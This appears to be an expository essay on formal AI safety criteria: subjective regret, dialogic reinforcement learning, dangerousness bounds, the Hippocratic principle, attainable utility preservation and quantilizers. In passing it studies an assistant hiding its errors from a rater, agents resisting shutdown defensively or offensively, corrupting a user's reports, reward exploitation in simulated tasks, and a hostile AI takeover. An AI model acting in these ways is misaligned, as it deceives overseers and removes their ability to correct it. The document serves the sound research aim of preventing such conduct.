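The installing assistant learned to hide its errors because the rater judged each installation by what she could see afterwards. If she had judged the assistant's plans beforehand instead, she would have picked the honest one, because by her own figures showing any errors is worth more on average than hiding them. Kosoy's notion of subjective regret relies on judgements made beforehand. It scores an agent's whole policy by what the user believes the policy would lead to, and compares the agent with an ideal one that starts with all of the user's knowledge.

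### The definition

Let a reality $\rho$ consist of an environment and a reward function, and let $\zeta$ stand for the user's beliefs, which give each reality a probability. By the user's beliefs, the value of a policy $\pi$ is its average over the realities she considers possible:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\zeta(\pi) = \sum_\rho \zeta(\rho)\, \mathrm{EU}_\rho(\pi)$$

Ordinary regret uses the true environment $\mu$, and subjective regret puts the user's beliefs in its place:

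$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi') - \mathrm{EU}_\mu(\pi)$$

$$\mathrm{SReg}_\zeta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{EU}_\zeta(\pi') - \mathrm{EU}_\zeta(\pi)$$

The agent doesn't know $\zeta$ at the start, so a subjective regret bound has to cover a class of possible users, either for each user individually or on average over the agent's prior. Kosoy suggests such a bound as the main formal criterion for alignment. As the agent plans further ahead, its average loss, judged by the user's beliefs, should approach zero.

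Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments for a long series of patients, and the user is sure that A cures 70% of them and B cures 40%. An ideal agent with her knowledge would always choose A. By her beliefs, an agent that chooses B one time in ten cures a fraction $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.67$ of patients, so its subjective regret is 0.03 per patient. Its subjective regret is the same even if she is wrong about B. The table shows what happens if A really cures 70% of patients but B cures 90%.

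| Policy | Subjective regret per patient | Ordinary regret per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.20 |
| B one time in ten | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0 |

The two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. But this user is unusually stubborn, since no number of cures would change her estimate for B. Another user might also expect B to cure 40% of patients, but because she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it cures 90% and a two-in-three chance that it cures 15%. With 1,000 patients to treat, an ideal agent with her beliefs would test B. Giving B to the first ten patients would cure three fewer of them on average than giving them A, but the results would almost always show which rate is right. If B cures 90%, the agent can give it to the other 990 patients, who then have a better chance of a cure than with A. Under her beliefs, the expected gain from testing is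 about 62 cures overall, so an agent that always chooses A has a subjective regret of at least 0.06 per patient. To achieve low subjective regret, an agent must therefore explore whenever the user's uncertainty makes exploring worthwhile.

### What the agent no longer has to find out

No agent has a useful ordinary regret bound for the two buttons, one of which is a trap. Suppose the user is 99% sure that A is the good one. An agent that knows this presses A and has no subjective regret, because an ideal agent with her knowledge would do the same. If A is the bad button, both agents lose everything. The true environment doesn't have to be learnable, because the agent only has to do as well as someone with the user's knowledge could.

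But the user's beliefs must be learnable. If the agent can't tell whether its user is sure of A or sure of B, the earlier argument about the buttons applies to the two possible users. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least half of the attainable value according to the beliefs of one of them. It needs a way to find out what the user believes before it presses a button.

The reward can also stay hidden forever. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Kosoy derived a regret bound for an agent that can't perceive its reward but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may have drawbacks. Subjective regret doesn't require such an experiment. For example, a user may care whether patients feel pain under an anaesthetic that erases their memory of the operation. If she thinks the chance of pain is 5% with one drug and 1% with another, the second drug is better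 according to her beliefs, even if nobody ever finds out what the patients felt.

### The agent inherits the user's errors

An ordinary regret bound limits how often an agent actually commits a serious blunder. Under a subjective bound, the user's beliefs determine both how bad a blunder is and how likely it is. The agent will rarely do anything that she would expect to be a serious blunder, given her initial beliefs and what the agent has observed since. It may still do things that are disastrous in ways she considers impossible. For example, if she is certain that a herbal tea is harmless but it actually damages the liver, the ideal agent with her knowledge would serve it, so the bound allows other agents to serve it too.

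The user's own hypothesis space may not contain the truth. An agent that reasons perfectly from her beliefs can then become almost certain of something false, just as the agent with the coin did. The bound protects her from an agent that misjudges what she believes, but not from mistakes in her own beliefs.

Such an agent can also be more capable than its user, even though she can't imagine the world in enough detail herself. In a setting that Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning, the user's beliefs can refer to computations that she can't carry out. A chemist might believe that a drug is safe exactly if a certain simulation ends without a reaction, and give even odds of that happening because she has no computer powerful enough to run it. An agent with a powerful enough computer can run the simulation and act on the result, which is a good choice according to her beliefs. This makes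 the agent more capable wherever the user knows which computation matters, but if she trusts the wrong simulation, the agent will trust it too.

### Dialogic reinforcement learning

To learn the user's beliefs, the agent needs a way to communicate with her. Kosoy's proposal, dialogic reinforcement learning, lets the agent ask questions in a formal language that can describe its whole model of the world. The model covers how the environment works, what the user values, and anything that might manipulate her or corrupt her answers. The agent can ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity.

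The formal version of a useful question might be far too complicated for the user to read. The agent therefore attaches an explanation in ordinary language and tries to convince her that it is accurate. She accepts, rejects or grades the explanation, and answers the question if she can. Once they agree on some concepts, the agent can use these to explain harder ones, so they gradually build a shared language. The user can also ask the agent questions in ordinary language, which the agent translates into the formal language for her approval.

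The user's beliefs have to cover what would happen if the agent behaved in ways it never will. Kosoy proposes that the user think of the agent's policy as her own choice, as if she were writing its program. Everything the agent then does and sees counts as a consequence of that choice.

Kosoy describes the scheme as preliminary and poses its first theoretical question as an open problem about a much simpler game. The agent has a prior over what the user might believe, and at each step it either asks a question or takes an action. An action earns a reward and ends the game. A question gets the user's answer, gets no answer, or ends the game with a reward of zero. The problem is to find assumptions under which an agent can provably use few questions to come close to the best expected reward, as judged by the user's beliefs.

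For example, suppose the agent knows that the user rates one treatment at 0.7 and the other at 0.4, but thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. If it acts without asking, it gets 0.55 on average. Asking would tell it which is better, but a question can be a trap, just as a button can, and this one has a 5% chance of ending the game. If the agent asks, it gets $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$ on average. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of ending the game is below about 21%.

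Kosoy's main precaution is quantilization, which here means choosing at random among the better questions instead of searching for the best one. It relies on the assumption that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a harmful one. To guard against misleading explanations, the agent can also write the best rebuttal it can find to its own explanation. Its physical actions need a separate precaution, so it starts with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe.

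The scheme is also meant to work with a user who answers imperfectly. If she can't answer every question, the designers can either assume that her answers are enough or compare the agent with an ideal agent that knows only those answers. If she contradicts herself, the agent explains the contradiction and asks her to resolve it. If she changes an answer, the agent believes the later one.

Some of a user's answers may depend on the order of the questions. Kosoy argues that if a user's beliefs are incoherent enough to allow several equally plausible interpretations, the agent learning any of them should be good enough. That seems reasonable for small matters, but it is less reassuring if an irreversible operation is preferable under one interpretation and forbidden under another.

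### When the user changes her mind

The definition of subjective regret assumes that the user starts with one set of beliefs and revises it by Bayes' rule. People also change their minds for reasons that no such rule can explain. To allow for this, Kosoy treats the user as a separate player in a game after each history $h$ of actions and observations. That player chooses the agent's next action and values the results by the beliefs and rewards the user has at that point. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own choice.

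Let $V_h$ be the value of the equilibrium to the player at $h$, and let $Q_h(a)$ be its value to her if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the equilibrium afterwards. The difference between them, called a Bellman error, is what she loses if the agent takes action $a$. Dynamically subjective regret adds up these losses over the histories that actually occur. With later losses discounted, it is

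$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(V_{h_t} - Q_{h_t}(a_t)\right)\right].$$

If the agent follows the equilibrium, every term is zero. If the user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule on what the agent observes, the new definition agrees with the old one.

Suppose the user rates treatment A at 0.7 and B at 0.4 on Monday, then reverses the ratings on Tuesday after talking to a friend. An agent that gives A on both days has no regret when judged by her Monday beliefs. Its dynamically subjective regret is 0.3 (before discounting), because it gave A on Tuesday, when she rated B 0.3 higher.

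This definition also applies to the woman who asks her robot for a six o'clock alarm and then wants to sleep in. The robot should act on her wishes at the time of each decision, so at six it lets her sleep. The evening before, if she expects to give in, it could put the alarm clock on the far side of the room. Someone who thinks the evening's request should be binding could reasonably object, since Kosoy's definition stipulates, rather than proves, that her wishes at the time are the ones that count.

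One advantage is that the agent can't lower its regret by talking the user into wanting something easier. Persuading her is an action, and the player at that moment judges it by the preferences she has before she is persuaded. Kosoy distinguishes this from helping someone learn what she already wants. For example, a person may be unsure whether she would enjoy living abroad, and a long visit could help her find out. An agent following the equilibrium policy has a reason to encourage the visit, but also to avoid changing what she wants. It tells the two apart using her beliefs about how an experience would affect her.

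The agent can also use her beliefs about her own future judgement to decide when to wait. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that an irreversible operation is right for her, and it is worth 10 if it is and −10 if it isn't. Operating today is worth 2. If a week's delay subtracts 1, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$ when she expects to know the answer by then, but only 1 when she expects to be no wiser. The original version of dialogic reinforcement learning had a special procedure for such cases, in which the agent described the consequences of each answer and asked for a firm one just before it had to act. Kosoy notes that the dynamic version makes this procedure unnecessary.

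Using the user's present beliefs may also be safer than predicting what she would say after years of reflection. An agent that makes such predictions might foresee a future in which a hostile AI has taken over and is writing the answers, and would then follow that AI's instructions today. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent may still predict the user's later opinions, but it weighs them by how much she trusts them now. The agent therefore takes into account the risk that someone might tamper with her future answers if she is aware of it, but if the danger has never occurred to her, the agent inherits that error too.

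### Strong enough to do harm and too weak to know better

Kosoy herself raises the most serious criticism of this criterion: the bound "guarantees nothing" if the user's beliefs are too complex for the agent to model. She considers the criterion correct if the agent's prior allows it to model those beliefs accurately. The agent no longer has to consider every possible environment, but it still needs a well-specified hypothesis space for the user's beliefs.

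Kosoy describes the criterion as not robust to scaling down, which means that it may not protect people if the agent is less capable than its designers assumed. The guarantee depends on the agent's ability to model the user, and an agent that does this poorly may still have enough power to cause damage.

Suppose the user believes that treatment A cures 70% of patients, and that treatment B cures 80% but kills the one in a hundred who takes blood thinners. She values a cure at 1 and a death at −100. The table compares three agents according to her beliefs.

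| Agent | What happens | Value per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Can only give advice, which the doctors ignore | Everyone gets A | 70 |
| Can prescribe, but can represent only one success rate per treatment | Everyone gets B | −20.8 |
| Can prescribe and can represent exceptions | Patients on blood thinners get A and the rest get B | 79.9 |

The second agent isn't malicious, and it may perfectly predict the user's answers about ordinary patients, but it lacks the one distinction that would have stopped it. A subjective regret bound for the third agent does not apply to the second, and an agent that becomes more capable over time might pass through the second stage before reaching the third.

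An incomplete model, which describes only some features of the user's beliefs, might help. The agent could learn, for instance, that she considers some treatments deadly for some patients, without knowing exactly which. Kosoy thinks this may not be enough, because the features the agent learns may not include the ones that matter.

She also suggests adding a hypothesis that all the agent's other assumptions are wrong and that shutting down is far better than anything else. The agent shuts down if it thinks the user would probably confirm this hypothesis when asked, now or at any later time when the user's judgement is uncorrupted. The hypothesis also becomes more probable when the agent notices a pattern its other assumptions can't explain.

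The coin example shows how well this can work. In that example, 50 heads in 100 tosses made the agent almost certain that the chance of heads was 0.3. Suppose the agent had also given a 1% probability to a fallback hypothesis under which every possible bias is equally likely. Those tosses are about 760 times as likely under the fallback as under the 0.3 hypothesis, so the fallback's probability rises to about 94%.

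But the fallback must be able to express the pattern that the other hypotheses miss. An agent that can't connect deaths with blood thinners may treat the deaths as bad luck. Kosoy also points out that the user might recognize the problem only after a catastrophe. She regards the fallback as extra protection for a system that is already close to safe.

Kosoy considers CIRL no better in this respect, since it also guarantees nothing when the hypothesis space is misspecified. Even in the well-specified case, she argues, CIRL may not allow a general guarantee, because the robot might never get the information it needs. Subjective regret has an advantage here, because the ideal agent knows only what the user knows, and the real agent can ask the user about it. To protect users whose beliefs the agent can't model, Kosoy separately requires a limit on what she calls dangerousness, which compares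 running the agent with following the baseline policy.

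## Can safety mean doing no worse than leaving the agent switched off?

A limit on dangerousness should protect people even from an agent that can't model its user's beliefs. Informally, running the agent shouldn't make things worse than not running it. Kosoy requires only that such an agent never fail catastrophically compared with the baseline policy. She doesn't require it to approach the best possible performance, because no agent could do that in every world that fits her basic assumptions.

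### Two runs that end the same way

Choose an event $S$ that the agent would notice if it happened. In one run, the baseline policy is in control until $S$, and then the subjectively optimal policy takes over, which is the best policy according to the user's beliefs. In the other run, the agent is in control until $S$, and then the same optimal policy takes over. The agent's $S$-dangerousness is the expected utility of the first run minus that of the second:

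$$D_S(\pi) = \mathrm{EU}_\zeta(\pi_{\mathrm{base}\to S}) - \mathrm{EU}_\zeta(\pi_{\to S})$$

If this is zero or negative, the agent does at least as well as the baseline.

The simpler comparison, which leaves out $S$ and lets both runs continue unchanged, can miss the loss of something valuable. Suppose a clinic cures 60% of its patients and keeps a freezer of old tissue samples. The user believes the best policy could use the samples to develop a treatment that cures 90%, but neither the clinic's staff nor the agent knows how. The agent throws the samples away to save electricity. The clinic still cures 60% of patients, just as it would have without the agent, so the simpler comparison shows no harm.

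| | Baseline first | Agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The optimal policy takes over at $S$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With $S$ included, the agent's dangerousness is 0.3. The optimal policy represents a better system that people might build later, and the agent has destroyed an opportunity that only such a system could have used. Nobody knows when a better system will arrive, so Kosoy wants a bound that holds for every $S$.

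The agent can still start operations that take time. If $S$ falls in the middle of one, the optimal policy finishes it, and the agent is penalized only for what the optimal policy can't repair. An agent that always follows the baseline has zero dangerousness, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that an agent is useful. Kosoy relies on the subjective regret bound for that.

### Adding up the losses

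Dangerousness can also be calculated one action at a time, using the Bellman errors that define dynamically subjective regret. Let $V_h$ be the value, after history $h$, of following the baseline until $S$ and the optimal policy from then on. Let $Q_h(a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ first and then doing the same. The dangerousness of the agent is the expected sum of the differences over all its actions before $S$:

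$$D_S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \text{ before } S} \gamma^t\left(V_{h_t} - Q_{h_t}(a_t)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the clinic's agent first relabels the samples, which raises the value from 0.90 to 0.92, and then throws them away, which lowers it to 0.60. Without discounting, the errors are $-0.02$ and $0.32$, which add up to the same 0.3 as before. The intermediate values cancel, so the sum always equals the difference between the two runs. An action that improves on the baseline has a negative error, which can offset some of the harm from other actions.

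Like dynamically subjective regret, this form of the definition covers a user who changes her mind, because each error can be evaluated using the beliefs and preferences she has at that moment.

### How such an agent responds to a shutdown

Kosoy illustrates the criterion with a user who tries to shut the agent down. The agent can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without irreversible damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible that makes the user stop trying. The baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown.

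Suppose she thinks each of the next 1,000 days is worth 0.001 with the agent off and nothing while it runs against her wishes.

| Response | Dangerousness by day 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Comply at once | 0 |
| Resist defensively for 3 days, then comply | 0.003 |
| Resist defensively for 300 days, then comply | 0.3 |
| Resist offensively, so that she can never switch it off | 1 |

If the bound is 0.01, the agent can put off complying for at most ten days. The bound limits lost value, so the permitted delay depends on how urgent she thinks the matter is. If she thought each hour of delay would lose a hundredth of the total value, the agent would have to comply within an hour.

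In the off-switch game, a robot that had excluded the harmful case ignored its owner because it calculated the value of stopping from its own list of rewards. Here the user's beliefs determine that value, but the agent still has to find out what she believes without assuming that her beliefs are among its hypotheses.

### Testing predictions without a prior

Kosoy argues that safety can mean doing no worse than leaving the agent switched off. She treats the user's beliefs as a mapping from questions to answers. The agent draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts the answers, and then asks the user. If the predictions keep turning out right, the agent has learned something about the user's beliefs that doesn't depend on any prior.

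For example, if a model of the user would get more than 1% of such questions wrong, the probability that it answers all 500 random questions correctly is less than $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. This is true whatever the user believes and however complicated her reasons are. If the agent tries 1,000 models, several bad ones might pass by luck, but with 1,200 questions the chance that any bad one passes is below 1%.

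The agent then takes only actions that this tested information shows to be safe. It may never find a model that passes, because there may be none within its reach. It may then have no effective strategy of its own, but it can still follow the baseline. A Bayesian agent with a misspecified hypothesis space has no such fallback and acts on the best of its bad hypotheses.

The test would probably have caught the prescribing agent from the last section, which overlooked the one patient in a hundred on blood thinners. It would be much less reliable for rarer exceptions. If treatment B killed one patient in 10,000, a test of 500 random cases would have only about a 5% chance of including such a patient. A low average error rate therefore isn't enough when rare mistakes are very harmful. The agent also doesn't choose its actions at random, and if it looks for the action its model rates most highly,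 it may find one of the few cases where the model is wrong.

### Certificates

A bound on dangerousness would also let designers use powerful methods that nobody understands theoretically. Kosoy suggests that such a system could attach a formal certificate to each action, which an ordinary program could check before the system acts. Designers would then need to trust only the checker, not the parts of the system that propose actions and write certificates. In the same way, someone can check a long proof line by line without knowing how its author thought of it.

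A certificate might derive a limit on an action's Bellman error from the user's tested answers. These limits would have to be strict, because the errors add up. If the total allowed is 0.01 and the agent takes 1,000 actions before $S$, the average error can't exceed 0.00001. The checker also checks only the agent's official actions, so it would miss an untrusted component that broke out of its computer.

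### The rebuttal that nobody has tried

In dialogic reinforcement learning, the agent writes rebuttals to its own explanations. Kosoy also argues that if this precaution is necessary, the bound seems infeasible, because even an agent that has become certain how the user would answer a question can't be certain that no rebuttal would change that answer.

Suppose the agent tells the user that the tissue samples are useless, and she agrees to throw them away. Out of a million possible arguments, perhaps only one would change her mind, by pointing out that some of the samples come from patients with a disease that has since disappeared. If the agent tries 500 arguments at random, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding that one. Random testing can show that such arguments are rare, but it can't rule out the single argument that would be enough to change her mind.

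A more intelligent search would find good rebuttals more often, but designers would have to assume that it finds the decisive ones. They could also assume that a user who has heard a few strong rebuttals rarely changes her mind again. The agent can't fully test either of these assumptions about people. The objection is therefore serious for the scheme as Kosoy describes it, though it wouldn't apply if designers had another way to prevent misleading explanations.

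### What the bound still assumes

The bound should hold in every world that satisfies some basic assumptions, whatever else is true there. Kosoy gives these as examples:

- **The baseline policy is fairly safe.** The criterion is relative, so if the baseline leads to disaster, the agent may do so too. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for an agent that writes reports, but not for one that is driving a car on a motorway.
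- **Most questions are fairly safe.** The agent learns about the user by asking her things, and the answers would be worthless if ordinary questions manipulated her.
- **Her beliefs don't change too fast.** Otherwise, the answers she gave during the test might no longer apply when the agent acts on them.

These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that the agent's hypotheses include a complete and accurate account of the user. An engineer could examine a baseline policy directly, for instance by looking at what happened when people followed it. But the criterion still judges harm by the user's beliefs, so it misses the same harms that subjective regret misses.

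A bound also has to be small compared with what is at stake, and Kosoy's definition doesn't say where a loss becomes a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, provide a scale for this. Their baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the value the designer expects if nobody deploys the agent. Their orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, as if every block in a Minecraft city had been replaced at random. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

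$$V \le \eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

In Marklund and colleagues' example, a state moves around a 48 × 48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from improvements people have already made and 3.7 from those they will make later. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7 has destroyed about a tenth of the benefit, and one that achieves 0 has destroyed all of it. They measure from the orthogonal value rather than the worst possible outcome because only a malicious agent would aim for the worst, and they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product.

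Their scale has no equivalent of $S$. It would register the loss of the tissue samples only if the designer expected someone to use them. They also offer only a definition, and leave others to design an agent that stays above the threshold.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for preventing side effects. The agent has a main reward $R$ and a list of $k$ auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with what people want. It loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. In its basic form, the agent maximizes

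$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well it could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot can knock over a vase or take a detour that lowers its reward by 0.1. It has three auxiliary goals, and breaking the vase would lower its ability to achieve one of them from 0.9 to 0. The average change is 0.3, so the robot takes the detour if $\lambda$ is more than 1/3. If none of the auxiliary goals involved the vase, the robot would break it.

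When Kosoy proposed the dangerousness bound, Turner commented that it seemed close or even identical to AUP. Her shutdown example reminded him of his own arguments that AUP could avoid catastrophes and thereby lead to something like corrigibility. Kosoy saw some similarity but also major differences. The bound is a condition that any given algorithm may or may not meet, while AUP is a particular way to modify a learning algorithm. She added that one could prove a regret bound for AUP's modified reward, but that would still be a different condition. Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish a baseline for measuring an agent's impact from one for judging its performance.

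Turner is right about the underlying idea, because the optimal policy that takes over at $S$ achieves whatever is still attainable, so dangerousness includes any loss of attainable utility. But dangerousness measures this loss by the user's own preferences, while AUP substitutes a list of auxiliary goals. AUP therefore doesn't require knowing what the user believes, but it relies on the hope that preserving the ability to pursue those goals also preserves what she cares about. AUP also penalizes changes in either direction. An agent that doubled its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals would be penalized, which discourages it from gaining power, whereas dangerousness counts an improvement for the user in the agent's favour.

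*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of the AUP penalty based on the agent's beliefs about the state. One of the auxiliary values can be whether the off switch still works. The agent ranks its goals in strict order, with the impact penalty fourth and the ordinary task fifth, so no amount of success at the task can justify a larger penalty. The paper proves that in a single step, this agent waits and preserves the switch in cases where an agent that only maximized expected reward would not. Because the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, an agent that wrongly believed an action left the switch intact would have no reason to avoid it.

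### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a related criterion, named after the doctors' rule of doing no harm. Given the user's beliefs, the expected outcome of running the AI should be no worse than that of her handling things without it. If she can either run such an AI now or keep working on better designs, she therefore expects running it to be at least as good.

The formal version assumes that the user and the AI share one set of controls, and that the AI decides at each step which of them acts. Let $\upsilon$ be a possible universe, which includes an environment, the user's policy $\pi_u$ and her values. For any event $T$ at which someone might measure the outcome, let $U_\upsilon$ and $A_\upsilon$ be the expected value at $T$ if the user or the AI, respectively, has been in charge. The principle requires that

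$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\left[\max(U_\upsilon - A_\upsilon,\, 0)\right] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } T,$$

where $\epsilon$ is small and $\zeta$ here stands for the AI's prior over universes.

The maximum prevents the AI from offsetting harm in one universe with benefits in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI leaves the user 0.2 better off in one and 0.1 worse off in the other. On average she gains 0.05, but the left side of the inequality is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, so the AI breaks the rule if $\epsilon$ is 0.01. However, the left side is again an average over the AI's prior, so harm in a universe that the prior leaves out adds nothing to it, however severe the harm is.

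The AI can always meet the requirement by leaving everything to the user. To show that it can do better, Kosoy describes a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. As the user works on a difficult task, she keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail by various future times if she continues alone. The AI learns to predict what she will do and what she will report. If it simply maximized the optimism of her reports, it could do so by getting her drunk, so Kosoy counts any such corruption of the user's reports as failing the task.

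*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains the solution, a form of quantilization, with an example. Suppose the user correctly believes that she has at most a 1% chance of failing in the next hour. The AI randomly samples five things she might do in that hour from its model of her behaviour, and picks the one it predicts will lead to the most optimistic report. In the worst case, it picks a disastrous option whenever one is among the five, so the risk rises to at most 5%.

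Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the benefit. If her chance of eventual success is 30%, and the AI's choice raises it to 40% whenever nothing goes wrong, the overall chance is at least $0.95 \times 0.4 = 38\%$. The AI can then repeat the process for the next hour. If each hour really carried a 5% risk, the reported chance after ten hours would have to exceed 50% to offset the accumulated risk.

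The periods have to be short because the task is difficult. If the user thinks she has a 70% chance of eventually failing, choosing among five of her long-term plans gives no useful limit on the risk. Many of the plans that appear to succeed may also have only corrupted her reports. She can be much more confident that she won't fail within the hour.

A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* worries that many small selections could add up to an unaligned intelligence that pursues its own ends through human-like behaviour. Kosoy replies that the AI has no long-term goal of its own in this protocol. It selects each short manoeuvre by how the user will rate her prospects at the end of it. This answers the worry about a hidden goal, but it makes the method depend heavily on the user's judgement. Another critic points out that people often misjudge the strongest chess moves.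 Kosoy replies that an AI using this method could still play much better than its user, by repeatedly reaching positions that she recognizes as good but would need luck to reach. Kosoy accepts that it might lose to an AI without such limits.

The principle also clarifies what corrigibility means. As Carey's faulty robot showed, a mistake in building an AI can also make it resist correction. Kosoy concludes that corrigibility makes sense only if designers state which parts of the system they assume to be free of mistakes. For a Hippocratic AI, they assume that some information about the user's policy and preferences is reliable, though it can be incomplete. To resist an upgrade, the timeline-driven AI would need a plan that stays close to what the user might do herself and ends with her reporting better prospects. Kosoy thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist.

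She offered the protocol as evidence that the principle is achievable, and later noted that her description wasn't entirely right and linked to a better version. Nobody seems to have published a theorem since then that limits the dangerousness of a learning agent. The main proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which aims to learn the user's values and act on them. More recently, Kosoy co-wrote a paper on regret bounds for agents whose models give a set of probability distributions for each decision instead of a single one.

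## Can harm be limited without any model of what is harmful?

In the Hippocratic protocol, the AI samples five things its user might do and picks the most promising one, so a disaster is at most five times as likely as if the user had acted instead. This limit holds for any disaster, even one the AI can't recognize. Jessica Taylor developed this idea into a general design called the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't penalize causing a crash. An agent that maximizes profit will crash the market if that pays best, but a quantilizer picks at random from the more profitable things an ordinary trader might do, and ordinary traders rarely crash markets.

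### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a baseline policy $\pi_0$ that assigns probability $\pi_0(a)$ to each action $a$, a utility function $U$, and a fraction $q$. It ranks the actions by $U$ and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the baseline's probability. It then picks one of these at random, giving each action probability $\pi_0(a)/q$, except that an action on the boundary may get less. With $q = 1$ the agent follows the baseline, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches an agent that always takes the best action the baseline might take.

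Suppose a trader holds her shares half the time for a profit of 1, rebalances them 40% of the time for a profit of 2, and makes a shrewd trade 9.99% of the time for a profit of 5. Once in 10,000 decisions, she does something that earns her 100 but crashes the market, costing everyone else 1,000. The agent knows the profits but not the harm.

| $q$ | Chance of a crash | Average profit | Average profit minus harm to others |
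|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 5.10 | 4.10 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5.95 | −4.05 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100 | −900 |

With $q = 0.1$, the agent nearly always makes the shrewd trade. Reducing $q$ to 0.01 adds little profit and makes a crash ten times as likely.

### The bound and its proof

Let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, such as how much worse an action is than doing nothing, counted as zero if the action is better. The quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the baseline does. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

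$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a),$$

where $\pi_q$ is the quantilizer's policy. Its expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the baseline's. If $c$ is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. A baseline that causes one in 10,000 choices then limits a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ to one in 100.

The cost function appears only in the proof, and the agent never estimates it, so there is no hypothesis space over rewards or costs that could leave out the true one. In the off-switch game, a robot that had excluded the harmful case acted every time. A quantilizer that had also excluded that case would take the harmful action at most $1/q$ times as often as the baseline. This bound holds even if the quantilizer's utility function is completely wrong, though the quantilizer may then be useless.

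### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of any policy that meets this bound for every possible cost. If $a$ is the only costly action, the bound requires that $a$ be at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the baseline. Any action could be the costly one, so the cap must apply to every action. As Carey explains in a 2019 post, *When to use quantilization*, the best policy under such a cap gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows and gives the others none, which is what a quantilizer does.

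*Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem matters more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. Designers can use it to decide what to do when they can easily specify a safe policy but know only that the costs aren't negative. Designers who know more can do better. If they knew about the crash in the trading example, they could remove the action that causes it from the baseline and safely use a much smaller $q$.

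### When good effects hide bad ones

The bound requires the baseline's harms to be small when counted separately from its benefits, and good overall results don't establish this. Suppose that holding her shares does 10 units of good and each shrewd trade does 50 units of harm, and that the agent knows about neither effect. The trader holds five times as often as she makes a shrewd trade, so the effects nearly cancel out and her overall record looks fine. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ almost always makes the shrewd trade and does about 50 units of harm each time. This is consistent with the theorem, because her expected harm was already about 5.

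Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, analyses this by splitting the true reward into an explicit part $U$ and an implicit part $I$ that the agent doesn't know. The designers assume that the baseline's average implicit reward is at least $-k$. If $I$ is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

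In the first trading example, $k$ is 0.1, and since all the harm comes from the highest-ranked action, the last column of the table equals this lower bound. Designers therefore don't need a model of what is harmful, but they do need an estimate of $k$ to choose a sensible $q$. If $I$ has an upper limit above zero, a weaker bound holds. If $I$ has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the baseline has a guarantee.

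Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the agent was supposed to keep a hopping robot moving forward but was rewarded for making it lean forward. In another, the agent played video pinball and could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the misleading reward exploited it and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation of human players on the hopping task, but somewhat worse on the other two. The theorem applied only to pinball. The quantilizers had only samples of human play and used neural networks to imitate the best of them, so they didn't follow the exact policy that the theorem describes.

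### Many choices in a row

The bound becomes much weaker if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose some harm takes ten steps, and a person who has taken the earlier steps takes the next one a tenth of the time, so she completes the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. If $U$ ranks each of these steps highest, an agent with $q = 0.1$ takes all ten with certainty. In general, $n$ separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by $1/q^n$.

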